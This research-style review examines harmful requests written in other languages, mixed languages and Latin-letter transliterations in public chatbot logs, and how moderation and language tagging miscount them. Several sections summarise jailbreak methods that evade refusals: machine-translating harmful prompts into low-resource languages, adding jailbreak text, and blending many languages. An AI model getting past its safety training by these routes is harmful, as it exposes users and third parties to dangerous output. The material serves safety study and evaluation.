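# Non-English, code-mixed and romanised harmful requests in real chatbot traffic

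## The public chat logs and the terms needed to read them

Some requests to chatbots could hurt people if the chatbot complied, such as requests for instructions for violence, help with a fraud, or abuse aimed at a person or group. Companies train their models to refuse these requests, and researchers test how well the refusals hold. Most of those tests are in English or translated from English, but users also write in Chinese, Russian or Bengali, mix two languages in one sentence, and type one language in the letters of another. Where the messages come from and what labelled them strongly affect estimates of how much harmful traffic takes these forms, how far those estimates can be trusted, and whether safety systems appear to do worse on such messages than on plain English.

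A Hindi speaker asking about the weather in Delhi can type "आज दिल्ली में मौसम कैसा है?" in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, or "aaj dilli mein mausam kaisa hai?" in Latin letters. The second version is romanised text, meaning a language with its own script typed in Latin letters. It has no fixed spelling, so "mein" may also be spelled "me" or "mai". The speaker can also use an English noun in the Hindi sentence, as in "aaj Delhi mein weather kaisa hai?" Linguists call the use of two or more languages in one message or conversation code-switching or code-mixing. Hindi is the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar.

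A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, regardless of how many people speak it. Yoruba, for example, is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers.

Chat logs are released collections of conversations that real users had with a chatbot, and they provide evidence of what people really type. The prompts in them are naturally occurring, meaning that users typed them for their own purposes. A red-team set instead contains harmful prompts that somebody wrote or generated to test a model. Researchers who want real messages in many languages have mainly used two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

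### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

WildChat is a collection of conversations from a free chatbot that researchers ran on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. The chatbot used OpenAI's ChatGPT models, and the researchers paid for the access. Visitors did not need an account. In exchange for free use, they agreed that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations, along with the technical details that a browser sends with each request. The release of one million conversations covers April 2023 to May 2024, and a later, larger release continues the collection.

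OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so users there had an obvious reason to use a free way to reach it that required no account. Anonymity probably also appealed to people whose requests might have got an OpenAI account closed. Both effects would raise the shares of non-English and harmful messages above those on ChatGPT's own site, though nobody outside OpenAI can check by how much.

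WildChat also has little data on most of its users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the larger release, which has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, and found that nearly 95% of users had a single conversation and around 99% had fewer than ten. The mean was 1.8 conversations per user, with a standard deviation of about 248. That spread is possible only if at least one "user" contributed more than 30,000 conversations, which suggests a program, or many people behind one network address, rather than one person typing. For a language with few conversations in the log, one such source could supply most of the data, and counts by conversation may then differ considerably from counts by user.

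*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released one million conversations with 25 models, dating from April to August 2023. LMSYS, a group of university researchers centred on Berkeley, collected them from its online demo of Vicuna, an open chat model it had trained, and from Chatbot Arena, its site where visitors compare two models' answers side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 network addresses. Users did not register, and they consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations with personal information but deliberately kept unsafe ones so that others could study them.

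Zheng and colleagues say that most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. This complicates any count of harm, because a hobbyist who asks a new model for something terrible may only want to see whether it refuses, and readers of the log can't distinguish that person from someone who wants the answer. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages built on one template, which they thought scripts might have submitted in batches. They left these duplicates in the dataset.

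The rate of harm recorded on the site also depended on which models it offered. An automatic classifier flagged something the user had written in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B, where most of the flagged content was sexual. Either people with such requests sought out the larger model or a few of them used it heavily.

Neither log is a sample of all chatbot users, because neither team drew its users at random from any population. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. A figure such as the percentage of harmful messages in Russian therefore describes only the visitors to one website over a certain period.

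### Shared links and donated histories

Later collections avoid some of these problems but introduce others. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered conversations that users had made public through the "share" button of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini or Claude. They found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses in the format of share links. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, with over 70% from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

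ShareChat's users did not know while typing that researchers would read their conversations. WildChat's users did, and people who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, an effect called observer bias. ShareChat is instead subject to self-selection, since few people publish a conversation that embarrasses or incriminates them. The same OpenAI classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat, and Yan and colleagues interpret the lower rate as a sign of self-selection. Observer bias alone would have made WildChat's rate the lower one, so it cannot be the stronger effect unless the two services drew different people.

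An extension called *sharetrawl* had grown to 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms by September 2026. Its maintainers point out that public datasets lag live traffic by six to twelve months, with WildChat's latest release ending in July 2025. They also note that these datasets often redact harmful output, which makes the redacted ones of little use for counting harm.

Researchers can also ask people for their complete ChatGPT history, which OpenAI lets every user download. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have met that condition, so the two sources cover almost entirely different kinds of user.

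Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, did the same in countries where mixed and romanised writing is common. They recruited and paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the crowd-work site Clickworker, and received 202,590 conversations. Two thirds of the donors were men, and many were college students. Most were proficient in English, which presumably lowers the share of their messages written in other languages.

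Donated histories begin years before the donor heard of the study, so there is little observer bias. But people with something to hide can decline to donate, and both studies set out to describe ordinary use and did not count harmful requests. Karnam and colleagues do not share their text with third parties. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered a public release like WildChat's but decided against it, because several years of one person's life events can identify that person even without a name. They publish labels for each conversation and let academic researchers apply to read part of the text. The older, less typical logs therefore remain the main openly available source for counting harmful messages.

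### How a message gets its labels

No one has read a million conversations. Software attaches both of the labels on which the counts rest.

Language identification software assigns a language to a piece of text, and the label it produces is called a language tag. The usual method is to count how often short strings of characters, called n-grams, occur in a large body of text in each language. The software then splits a new message into n-grams and picks the language in which that combination is most probable. The Hindi greeting "aap kaise hain" ("how are you") contains only six three-letter strings within its words: aap, kai, ais, ise, hai and ain. Probabilities estimated from so few strings are unreliable, according to the documentation of Lingua, the tool that produced the tags in WildChat and ShareChat.

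In the test results that accompany Lingua's *An accurate natural language detection library*, the tool correctly identifies 96% of full sentences but only 74% of single words, averaged over the 75 languages it covers. Its developer trained it on text from news websites, and it uses no dictionary. It scores 100% on Bengali even for single words, because no other language it covers uses the Bengali script. When a user types Bengali in Latin letters, that clue is missing, and the Bengali-script news text gives Lingua nothing to match the Latin spellings against.

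The language tags in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from Polyglot, which uses an older library called CLD2, according to Polyglot's *Language Detection*. Polyglot first looks for a highly reliable answer and, if it finds none, makes a best-effort guess. Each conversation has only one tag, so a conversation that starts in English and continues in Portuguese appears under a single language. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used langdetect, but they had so little trust in it on romanised Hindi and Urdu and on mixed text that for India, Nigeria and Pakistan they recorded only whether the language was English.

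The second label is the moderation label, which an automatic classifier gives a message to mark it as safe or harmful. Zheng and colleagues sent every message to OpenAI's moderation API, which scores text for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm and flags it if a score is high enough. They counted a conversation as unsafe if any message in it was flagged, whether the user's or the model's. About 5% of conversations were unsafe by this rule. Long conversations have more chances to be counted than short ones because they contain more messages.

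WildChat and ShareChat add a second classifier, the open-source Detoxify, and treat a message as toxic when its score exceeds 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detoxify supports only some languages, so Yan and colleagues had to leave 27% of ShareChat's messages unscored. Detoxify flagged a larger share of user messages than the OpenAI service did (4.1% of those it scored, against 2.9% across the whole collection) but a smaller share of the chatbots' replies (1.6% against 3.2%).

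### Harmful requests and toxic wording

Detoxify was trained on comments that people had marked as toxic. Its main score is for rude or disrespectful language, and the others cover severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. These scores all measure wording, whereas a request is harmful if the answer could do damage, even if the request contains no rude words. For example, a user might politely ask how to empty a neighbour's bank account, which is a harmful request, or swear at the chatbot because a spreadsheet formula won't work, which is toxic but not dangerous.

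OpenAI's categories match harmful requests more closely but still leave many out. None of the five in LMSYS-Chat-1M is meant for fraud, malicious code or drug-making. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations in that log, 62% carried the sexual label, which includes plain erotic fiction. One of the messages that Zheng and colleagues found the service had missed was a request to continue a sentence about getting away with killing a neighbour. So a study that reports the "harmful" share of a log by language is usually reporting the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or abusive. It would show little harm in a language whose speakers mostly asked for help with fraud in inoffensive language.

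### Recall, false positives and attack success

The counts below are invented. They describe one classifier on two batches of messages that are equally harmful.

| | English | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful, flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 35 |
| Harmless, flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 931 | 931 |
| Harmful, and the chatbot gave a harmful answer | 5 | 10 |

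Recall is the share of truly harmful messages that the classifier flags: 40 of 50 in English, or 80%, and 15 of 50 in romanised Hindi, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake, here 19 of 950, or 2%, in both batches. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, 40 of 59 in English (68%) and 15 of 34 in romanised Hindi (44%). F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

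F1 = 2 × (harmful and flagged) ÷ [2 × (harmful and flagged) + (harmless but flagged) + (harmful but missed)]

That gives 80 ÷ 109, or 0.73, for English and 30 ÷ 84, or 0.36, for romanised Hindi. A safety gap is the difference in such a measure between English and another language, script or mixture. Here, the safety gap in recall is 50 percentage points.

Both groups asked for harmful things at the same rate, but a chat log shows only the flags, 59 in the first batch and 34 in the second. A reader who had only the log would conclude that the Hindi speakers made such requests little more than half as often. To measure recall, people have to read the messages that the classifier did not flag. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled real messages from the Vicuna demo by hand, as this calculation requires, but they first removed all non-English input.

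Zheng and colleagues ran a smaller test on 110 messages, most of them toxic, that one version of OpenAI's moderation service had failed to flag. On these messages, the next version reached an F1 of 0.36, GPT-4 reached 0.71, and a version of Vicuna that they had trained for the task reached 0.65. The trained Vicuna is an early example of a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or harmful. Because they chose messages that an earlier version had missed, the scores measure performance on hard cases and provide little evidence about recall over the whole log.

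The last row of the table gives the chatbot's attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that it answers with harmful content, which is 10% in English and 20% in romanised Hindi. Often another classifier judges the answers. Zheng and colleagues took 50 jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) from their log and counted a success whenever OpenAI's service flagged the reply. The rates ran from 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat to 74% for Alpaca-13B, an open model with no safety training. This method counts a lewd but harmless reply as a success and may miss dangerous instructions written in a calm tone. If the judging classifier has lower recall in Hindi than in English, a model that gives harmful answers equally often in both languages will look safer in Hindi.

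## Three views of where the non-English safety problem lies

Most studies that compare languages find that chatbots refuse harmful requests less reliably in at least some languages than in English. Researchers interpret this result in three ways. On the attacker view, other languages are mainly a way for malicious people to get round safety training, so tests should look for the worst result in any language or mixture. On the ordinary-user view, the main victims are people who get weaker protection just because they write as they always do. On the measurement view, part of the gap comes from tests that use poor translations, ambiguous prompts and language mixtures that nobody writes. These views are compatible, and several papers support two of them, but each calls for different work.

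### Intentional and unintentional bypass

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drew the distinction behind the ordinary-user and attacker views. In its unintentional scenario, someone makes a request in their own language and gets past the safety training by accident. In the intentional scenario, a malicious user combines a harmful request in another language with jailbreak instructions.

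The paper's opening example is a question about hiding self-injury from other people. ChatGPT refused to answer it in English and Chinese but answered in Thai and Swahili. A Swahili speaker who asks this may well be in distress, and may not know that ChatGPT refused the same question in English.

The researchers built a red-team set called MultiJail by collecting 315 harmful English prompts, most of them opening lines from Anthropic's red-team conversations, and having native speakers translate them into nine languages. They sent each translation on its own to simulate the unintentional scenario, and added a popular English jailbreak to simulate the intentional one. They reasoned that a malicious user would search the web for the most effective jailbreak available.

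The two tests therefore differ only in the jailbreak text, and neither includes any information about what a real user wanted. An attacker with a translation tool would also send a bare translated prompt. Deng and colleagues use the same replies to simulate an attacker who tries several languages and succeeds if any of them works, so the replies support both views.

"Unintentional" describes the evasion, not the request. Someone who asks in Bengali how to steal a car may fully intend to steal it. Deng and colleagues also worry about people who "unknowingly encounter harmful or biased information", but a set of harmful prompts can't show how often that happens to people who ask innocent questions.

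### Other languages as a route for attackers

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. The attack took very little effort because it required no jailbreak text or knowledge of how the model worked, and the translation cost two US cents per thousand characters. A shortage of training data in a language used to be a problem mainly for its speakers, but they argue that it "now poses a risk to all LLMs users" because anyone can exploit it.

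One view attributes non-English safety failures to mismatched generalisation. A model picks up many languages from the text it first trains on, but it learns to refuse from later examples that are mostly in English. It may therefore understand a harmful request in Zulu well enough to answer it, but be less likely to refuse than it would be in English.

An attacker can also choose the language. A model that refuses reliably in eleven languages out of twelve still fails against someone who tries all twelve, and an average over the twelve hides this. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting a model's worst language next to its average. In one comparison they reanalysed, ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM-2 over ten languages but did worse in its weakest one, Bengali. They worry that companies might release such a model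 to Bengali speakers, so the argument for worst-case testing also supports the ordinary-user view.

The same logic justifies testing strange-looking prompts, since it makes no difference to an attacker whether anybody talks like this. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o combine up to ten languages in a single query. *Multilingual Blending* (2024) also tests artificial mixtures, and concludes that the multilingual ability that lets models understand these mixtures also undermines the models' safety training. Clumsy translation doesn't matter much either. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests a filter on uncorrected machine translations because this "reflects realistic attacker behavior".

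Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) argue in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* that the EU should make testing for multilingual jailbreaks mandatory. They consider these jailbreaks a possible systemic risk because someone who gets past a highly capable model's refusals might misuse the information it provides about hacking or about chemical and biological weapons. They don't want companies to solve the problem by making models worse in other languages. For example, telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer but less useful to people who need an answer grounded in their own language.

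Since 2023, the attacker view has had to change, and it is now more plausible as a claim that language adds to other techniques than as a claim that translation is enough. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that translating a single request into one of four African languages now rarely works. Spreading the request over a long conversation often works, but about as well in English. An attacker who can succeed in English therefore has little reason to switch languages.

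### Weaker protection for ordinary users

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, state the ordinary-user view most clearly. They write that current practice leaves users in the Global South "exposed to harms that are filtered out in English contexts". Organisations there often use a ready-made model whose developers designed its safety filters in English and checked them on well-resourced languages. Their users write in low-resource languages or mix Hindi or Arabic with English.

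The harms that concern them include misinformation and stereotypes about religion, migration or local politics, which few attackers would need a jailbreak to obtain. They also argue that corrections made in English often fail to carry over to languages such as Tamil or Kannada, so safety patches may become "English-only upgrades". They see this as a question of fairness because the failures mostly affect people who are already marginalised.

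*LSR* (2026) similarly concludes that systems are less safe in West African languages, including Yoruba and Igala, than their English scores suggest. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) point to one possible cause in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. The safety data for the African languages they studied had no native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content. Developers who list many languages as covered may therefore have no native-language examples on some of the most sensitive topics in one of those languages.

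Models can also misjudge messages that people type normally, with no attempt at disguise. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models sort real WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation into emergencies and non-emergencies. One user asked in romanised Hindi, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", meaning what one should and shouldn't do in the eighth month. GPT-4o judged the message too vague to classify, although it correctly treated a similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency. These messages are not harmful requests, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals.

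Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that classifiers judge wording rather than behaviour, so they can miss harm aimed at a community and also flag its harmless speech. A test made up only of attacks would not detect harmless speech being flagged.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a more thorough search for attacks would not be enough. A safety benchmark starts from a list of harms its developers wrote in advance. An automated attacker can search that list faster than a person can, but it won't find harms missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this with bank security in the early 1990s, when cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics while almost all cash-machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Gaikwad's proposed remedy is to involve evaluators from the places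 where people use the system.

Two of the papers that support the attacker view also support this one. In the GPT-4 paper, Yong and colleagues say that nearly 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages and can use chatbots with limited safety filters. Yoo and colleagues report that mixing just two languages produces more failures than using one, and infer that bilingual people could trigger the same failures with their "natural, practical language patterns". That inference is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4o, not bilingual users, wrote the mixtures from red-team prompts.

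### A gap that comes partly from the tests

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, make the central argument for the measurement view: an attack success rate is one number with many possible causes. To separate these, they borrow a method from educational testing, where a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model is the student and a safe response is the correct answer:

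P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in the given language. In the second, β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

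A high attack success rate in Bengali could come from any of these terms, and the remedies differ. More safety training in Bengali might help a model with a poor δ, but a large τ may mean that the prompt needs fixing. In MultiJail, for instance, translation had turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. Kanepajs and colleagues likewise found that some of the Latvian prompts that models had answered had become harmless in translation.

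Some prompts are not clearly harmful even in English. One in MultiJail asks how to *prevent* criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that gives sensible advice on such a prompt may look less safe than one that refuses. Zhang and colleagues also found that a sizeable minority of the model configurations they tested failed more often in English than in low-resource languages, which is hard to explain if safety protections learned in English simply weaken in other languages. But translation quality explained very little of the gap in their data, so the measurement view can't rest on bad translation alone.

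Machine-made mixed-language prompts may also differ from what bilingual people write. Bilingual people do not mix languages at random. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), participants worked with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork", where the article is feminine although the Spanish word for fork is masculine. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) finds important limits in how natural and faithful machine-made mixtures are. By contrast, *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) cites work in which such text largely followed natural patterns, apart from a tendency to repeat a word in both languages. However, combining two languages plausibly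 is much easier than combining ten.

Chance can also widen the measured gap between languages. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers test it on 100 messages per language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the best and worst languages would differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone. Their work therefore supports the measurement view as well as the ordinary-user view. Worst-case attack rates have a similar problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that trying several jailbreak texts on each prompt raises the total success rate partly because the attacker gets more attempts. Real attackers can also try repeatedly, so the total is a fair measure of exposure, but it is a poor way to compare one attempt in English with many in other languages.

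Measurement error can also hide a gap. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes "safety-by-failure", in which a model gives few harmful answers in a language because it doesn't understand the requests. For the same reason, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, first counts how often a model understood the prompt and then interprets its other scores. The measurement view is therefore better read as doubt about the gap's size than as a claim that the gap is small.

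### The cruxes

The three views disagree on five questions of fact. Few of the researchers make explicit forecasts, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Attacker view | Ordinary-user view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harmful traffic is not in English? | Perhaps little, but some of it from people who switch language to get an answer | A substantial amount, wherever many people write in other languages | Flags alone can't settle it, and checking labels and language tags by hand will change the count |
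| Do moderation labels miss it? | Yes, especially in the languages an attacker would pick | Yes, in everyday messages, and they also flag harmless ones | They err in both directions, so rankings of languages are unreliable |
| Do translated prompts represent it? | Well enough, since attackers use the same tools | No, and real messages would reveal failures that translations miss | No, and better prompts would change the gap and remove some of it |
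| Do systems handle romanised and mixed text worse? | Yes, and worst of all in mixtures of many languages | Yes, even in common spellings and two-language mixtures | Less than reported, once the text is natural and the model understands it |
| Do low-resource jailbreaks resemble real use? | They resemble real attacks, even if those are rare | Partly, because people make similar requests without any jailbreak text | Seldom, because few real messages look like the test prompts |

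A low count of harmful traffic would only slightly weaken the attacker view, because one successful request for help with a weapon could matter more than thousands of lewd messages. It would weaken the ordinary-user view more, but only if the labels had good recall in the relevant languages, so the first two questions have to be answered together.

The ordinary-user and measurement views agree that translated prompts make tests unrepresentative, but disagree about which way the tests are likely to err. Gaikwad expects machine-translated prompts to understate the danger because translation drops slang, code-mixing and local euphemism. Prompts from native speakers would help to show which view is right. Gaikwad also says that the argument for outside evaluators would be weaker if the harms missed by English tests turned out to be scattered at random across languages and countries.

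The cleanest test of romanised text keeps the content the same and changes only the script. Khullar and colleagues ran a version of this test with machine-translated medical prompts and still found a gap. This supports the ordinary-user view, but doesn't yet show that it holds for harmful requests.

Chat logs could help most with the last question. Someone who gets a refusal in English and then sends the same request in Zulu fits the intentional scenario, while someone who writes only in Zulu probably fits the unintentional one. Telling them apart requires each person's earlier messages, but nearly all WildChat users have only one conversation in the log.

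## How much chatbot traffic is not in English, and how far language tags can be trusted

The share of traffic that is not in English ranges from 8% to 54% in the public chatbot logs. Researchers need this baseline to work out how much harmful traffic is not in English. Most of the range probably reflects real differences in who used each site, but some of it depends on whether researchers count messages or conversations. Wrong language tags matter less for big languages, but they can account for most of the messages tagged as a small language, and they hide much of the romanised text.

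### Shares in the public logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report the figures below in *WildChat*, the paper that introduced that log. They used Lingua to assign a language to each turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply). They give the same breakdown for LMSYS-Chat-1M and for ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had made public.

| Share of turns | English | Chinese | Russian | French | Spanish | German | Other |
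|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.94% | 13.38% | 11.61% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 1.30% | 14.69% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.00% | 2.46% | 2.77% | 1.52% | 2.38% | 1.54% | 11.34% |
| ShareGPT | 92.35% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 1.92% | 0.31% | 0.32% | 4.91% |

About 47% of turns in WildChat and 22% in LMSYS-Chat-1M are therefore not in English. The columns suit WildChat better than LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Portuguese is the second most common language, according to Zheng and colleagues. Portuguese has no column, so it is counted under "other" languages, which make up 11%.

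Yan and colleagues found that 61.8% of ShareChat conversations were in English and 18.0% in Japanese, with every other language below 3%. Tagging errors can't explain why Chinese comes second in WildChat and Japanese in ShareChat, because both languages have distinctive scripts and Lingua identified both with 100% accuracy in its developer's tests, even from single words. The two logs come from different groups of people. WildChat offered a way to reach ChatGPT from China and Russia, while ShareChat contains only conversations that people chose to publish. It is unclear why so many ShareChat users wrote in Japanese.

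Zhao and colleagues also located WildChat's users by IP address, which gives a rough check on the language tags. About 16% of the addresses were in Russia and 15% in China or Hong Kong, close to the shares of Russian and Chinese turns. But the United States, Britain and Canada together had 27%, about half the English share. Much of WildChat's English therefore probably came from people in countries where English is not the main language, and some of them may have mixed their own language into it. India is not among the nine places listed, the smallest of which had 1.89% of addresses, so WildChat probably contains few messages from India in any script.

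English has a small majority of turns in WildChat, but not of conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from 478,498 English transcripts out of 1,039,785, or 46%. The two figures are compatible if English conversations ran longer. If every English turn belonged to a conversation tagged as English, those conversations would average about 2.9 turns and the rest about 2.2. Each language's share of harmful *conversations* should therefore be compared with its share of all conversations, which is 46% for English.

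### How the software decides

Lingua first determines the alphabet of the text and looks for characters that only one language uses. Thai script, for example, is enough to identify Thai. If several languages remain possible, Lingua drops those that don't fit the alphabet and compares how probable the message's character strings are in each of the others. Most tools use only strings of three characters, but Lingua uses every length from one to five, which gives it more evidence when a message is short.

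CLD2, the library inside Polyglot, also works with probabilities. When a text contains several languages, it returns the top three with their approximate proportions, according to Ooms's description of a version for the programming language R in *Google's Compact Language Detector 2*. The tool langdetect is another n-gram model. The widely used fastText library learns from labelled examples how strongly each word or character string indicates each language, then combines these signals for the whole message.

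These tools compare a message's spelling with the spelling in their training text, without understanding the message. By default, Lingua returns the most likely language even if the runner-up is close. Users can require a wider margin, but then many short texts get no language tag. In one example from Lingua's documentation, the tool chooses among four languages and gives "languages are awesome" a 93% probability of being English, but with a strict margin it returns no language.

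Lingua's developer tested several tools on English text of different lengths:

| Tool | Single words | Word pairs | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingua | 55% | 89% | 99% |
| langdetect | 23% | 59% | 99% |
| CLD2 | 12% | 55% | 100% |
| fastText | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Language identification tools perform similarly on full sentences. On single words, however, CLD2, which produced the language tags in LMSYS-Chat-1M, fails to identify 88% of the English ones. The test text came from websites, so accuracy is probably lower on chat messages with slang and typing errors.

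Despite these results, fastText is weak in some other languages. It recognised 21% of Yoruba sentences and 7% of Swahili words, compared with 96% and 60% for Lingua. One possible reason is that fastText is biased towards languages with a lot of training text. A tool with that bias would rarely label other text as Yoruba, but it would miss most of the text that is Yoruba. Closely related languages are hard to tell apart at any text length. Lingua identified only 28% of Malay sentences, presumably because Malay is so similar to Indonesian.

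A tool also can't report a language that it doesn't cover. Lingua's 75 languages do not include Hausa, Igbo, Kannada or Scots Gaelic, so a log that relies on Lingua won't show them. Yong, Menghini and Bach used Scots Gaelic, among other languages, to get past GPT-4's refusals. If someone tried this on WildChat's chatbot, the log would probably tag the request as Irish. Yan and colleagues name Lingua as their tool for ShareChat but count 95 languages, 20 more than Lingua's documentation lists. The extra ones must come from another tool or another way of counting.

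### Two taggers on the same log

Two teams tagged the same dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, with different software. Zheng and colleagues used Polyglot and found 154 languages. Zhao and colleagues used Lingua, counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts, and found 65.

Even so, Polyglot and Lingua give nearly the same share of English. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used the release's Polyglot tags and found 777,453 English conversations among the million, or 77.7%. Lingua's figure was 78.00%.

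The two figures match somewhat less closely than they seem to, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of turns. The English conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied contain 1,498,473 user turns. The whole log averages 2.02 turns per conversation and has about 2.02 million turns in total, so by this count English has 74% of turns. The four-point difference could come from English messages in conversations with another tag, or from disagreements over short messages. The non-English share is then between 22% and 26%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Both tools also rank Russian ahead of Chinese and Chinese ahead of Spanish.

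The number of languages is far less stable. The drop from 154 to 65 is partly due to the method, since Lingua can't report more than 75 languages and the minimum count removes rare ones. But false tags probably inflated Polyglot's total too. Zheng and colleagues list 96 languages for an earlier set of only 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, averaging 1.2 turns each. For Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, they list 35 languages where Zhao and colleagues list 11, although the two teams counted versions of different sizes. The number of languages reported for a log is therefore poor evidence that it contains enough real messages to study any particular language.

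### English messages in the small languages

Creo (2024), in *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* ("Do you speak Irish?"), combined WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to compare 28 European languages and found that short messages often had the wrong language tag. "Test", for example, was tagged as Estonian. Creo therefore removed every conversation whose first message had fewer than five words, and also removed those without toxicity scores. This left 781,376 conversations in the 28 languages. The two logs together contain about 1.2 million English conversations, so these steps must have removed more than a third of them.

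English is so common that even if software mislabels very few English messages, they can outnumber the real messages in a rarer language. Suppose a log of a million messages has the same share of English as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which gives 780,000 English messages, and that 100 of the others are in Estonian. If the software tags 0.1% of the English messages as Estonian and gets all the Estonian ones right, the messages tagged as Estonian will include 780 English ones and only 100 Estonian ones.

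English messages with an Estonian tag: 780,000 × 0.001 = 780

All messages with an Estonian tag: 780 + 100 = 880

English share of the "Estonian" messages: 780 ÷ 880 ≈ 89%

The general formula is

false share = (N × e) ÷ (N × e + n × r)

where N is the number of English messages, e is the share of them that get the wrong tag in question, n is the number of real messages in the small language and r is the share of those that the software recognises. If e were ten times lower, at 0.01%, English would still make up 44% of the "Estonian" messages. For a larger language, the same 780 errors hardly matter. Spanish, with 2.38% of turns, would have about 23,800 messages in a million, and 780 stray English ones would be only 3% of its total.

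An error rate of 0.1% is probably too high for full sentences and may be too low for very short messages. Lingua's documentation lists all its errors on German. Lingua mistook 0.4% of single German words for Estonian, but no full sentences. Its errors on single words were spread over 42 languages, including Yoruba and Maori, so a log with many one-word messages will seem to contain small amounts of many languages.

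A language can pass a minimum count through tagging errors alone. Zhao and colleagues counted any language that appeared in more than 100 WildChat prompts. WildChat has about 1.4 million English turns, so a language that nobody had written in would pass if Lingua wrongly gave its tag to slightly more than one English turn in 14,000.

Removing very short messages helps, but some mistagged messages may remain. In Creo's filtered data, users wrote an average of 89 words per conversation in English, 17 in Maltese and only 7 in Lithuanian. Languages with more conversations also tended to have longer ones, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be a perfect match). Creo suggests this may be because language communities use chatbots differently. But short English messages mistagged as other languages would produce the same pattern, because they lower the average most in languages with few real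 conversations.

Errors in language tags would carry over into any measure of harm that relies on them. If 89% of the messages tagged as Estonian in a log are really short English ones, the harm rate reported for Estonian is mostly the rate for short English messages.

### Romanised text under the wrong tag

Romanised text causes the opposite error. Lingua checks the alphabet first and rules out Hindi if a message contains only Latin letters. It then has to tag "Aap kaise hain" as a language normally written in Latin letters, such as English, Indonesian or Swahili. Longer messages get more reliable tags in most languages, but even a whole page of romanised Hindi would get a wrong tag.

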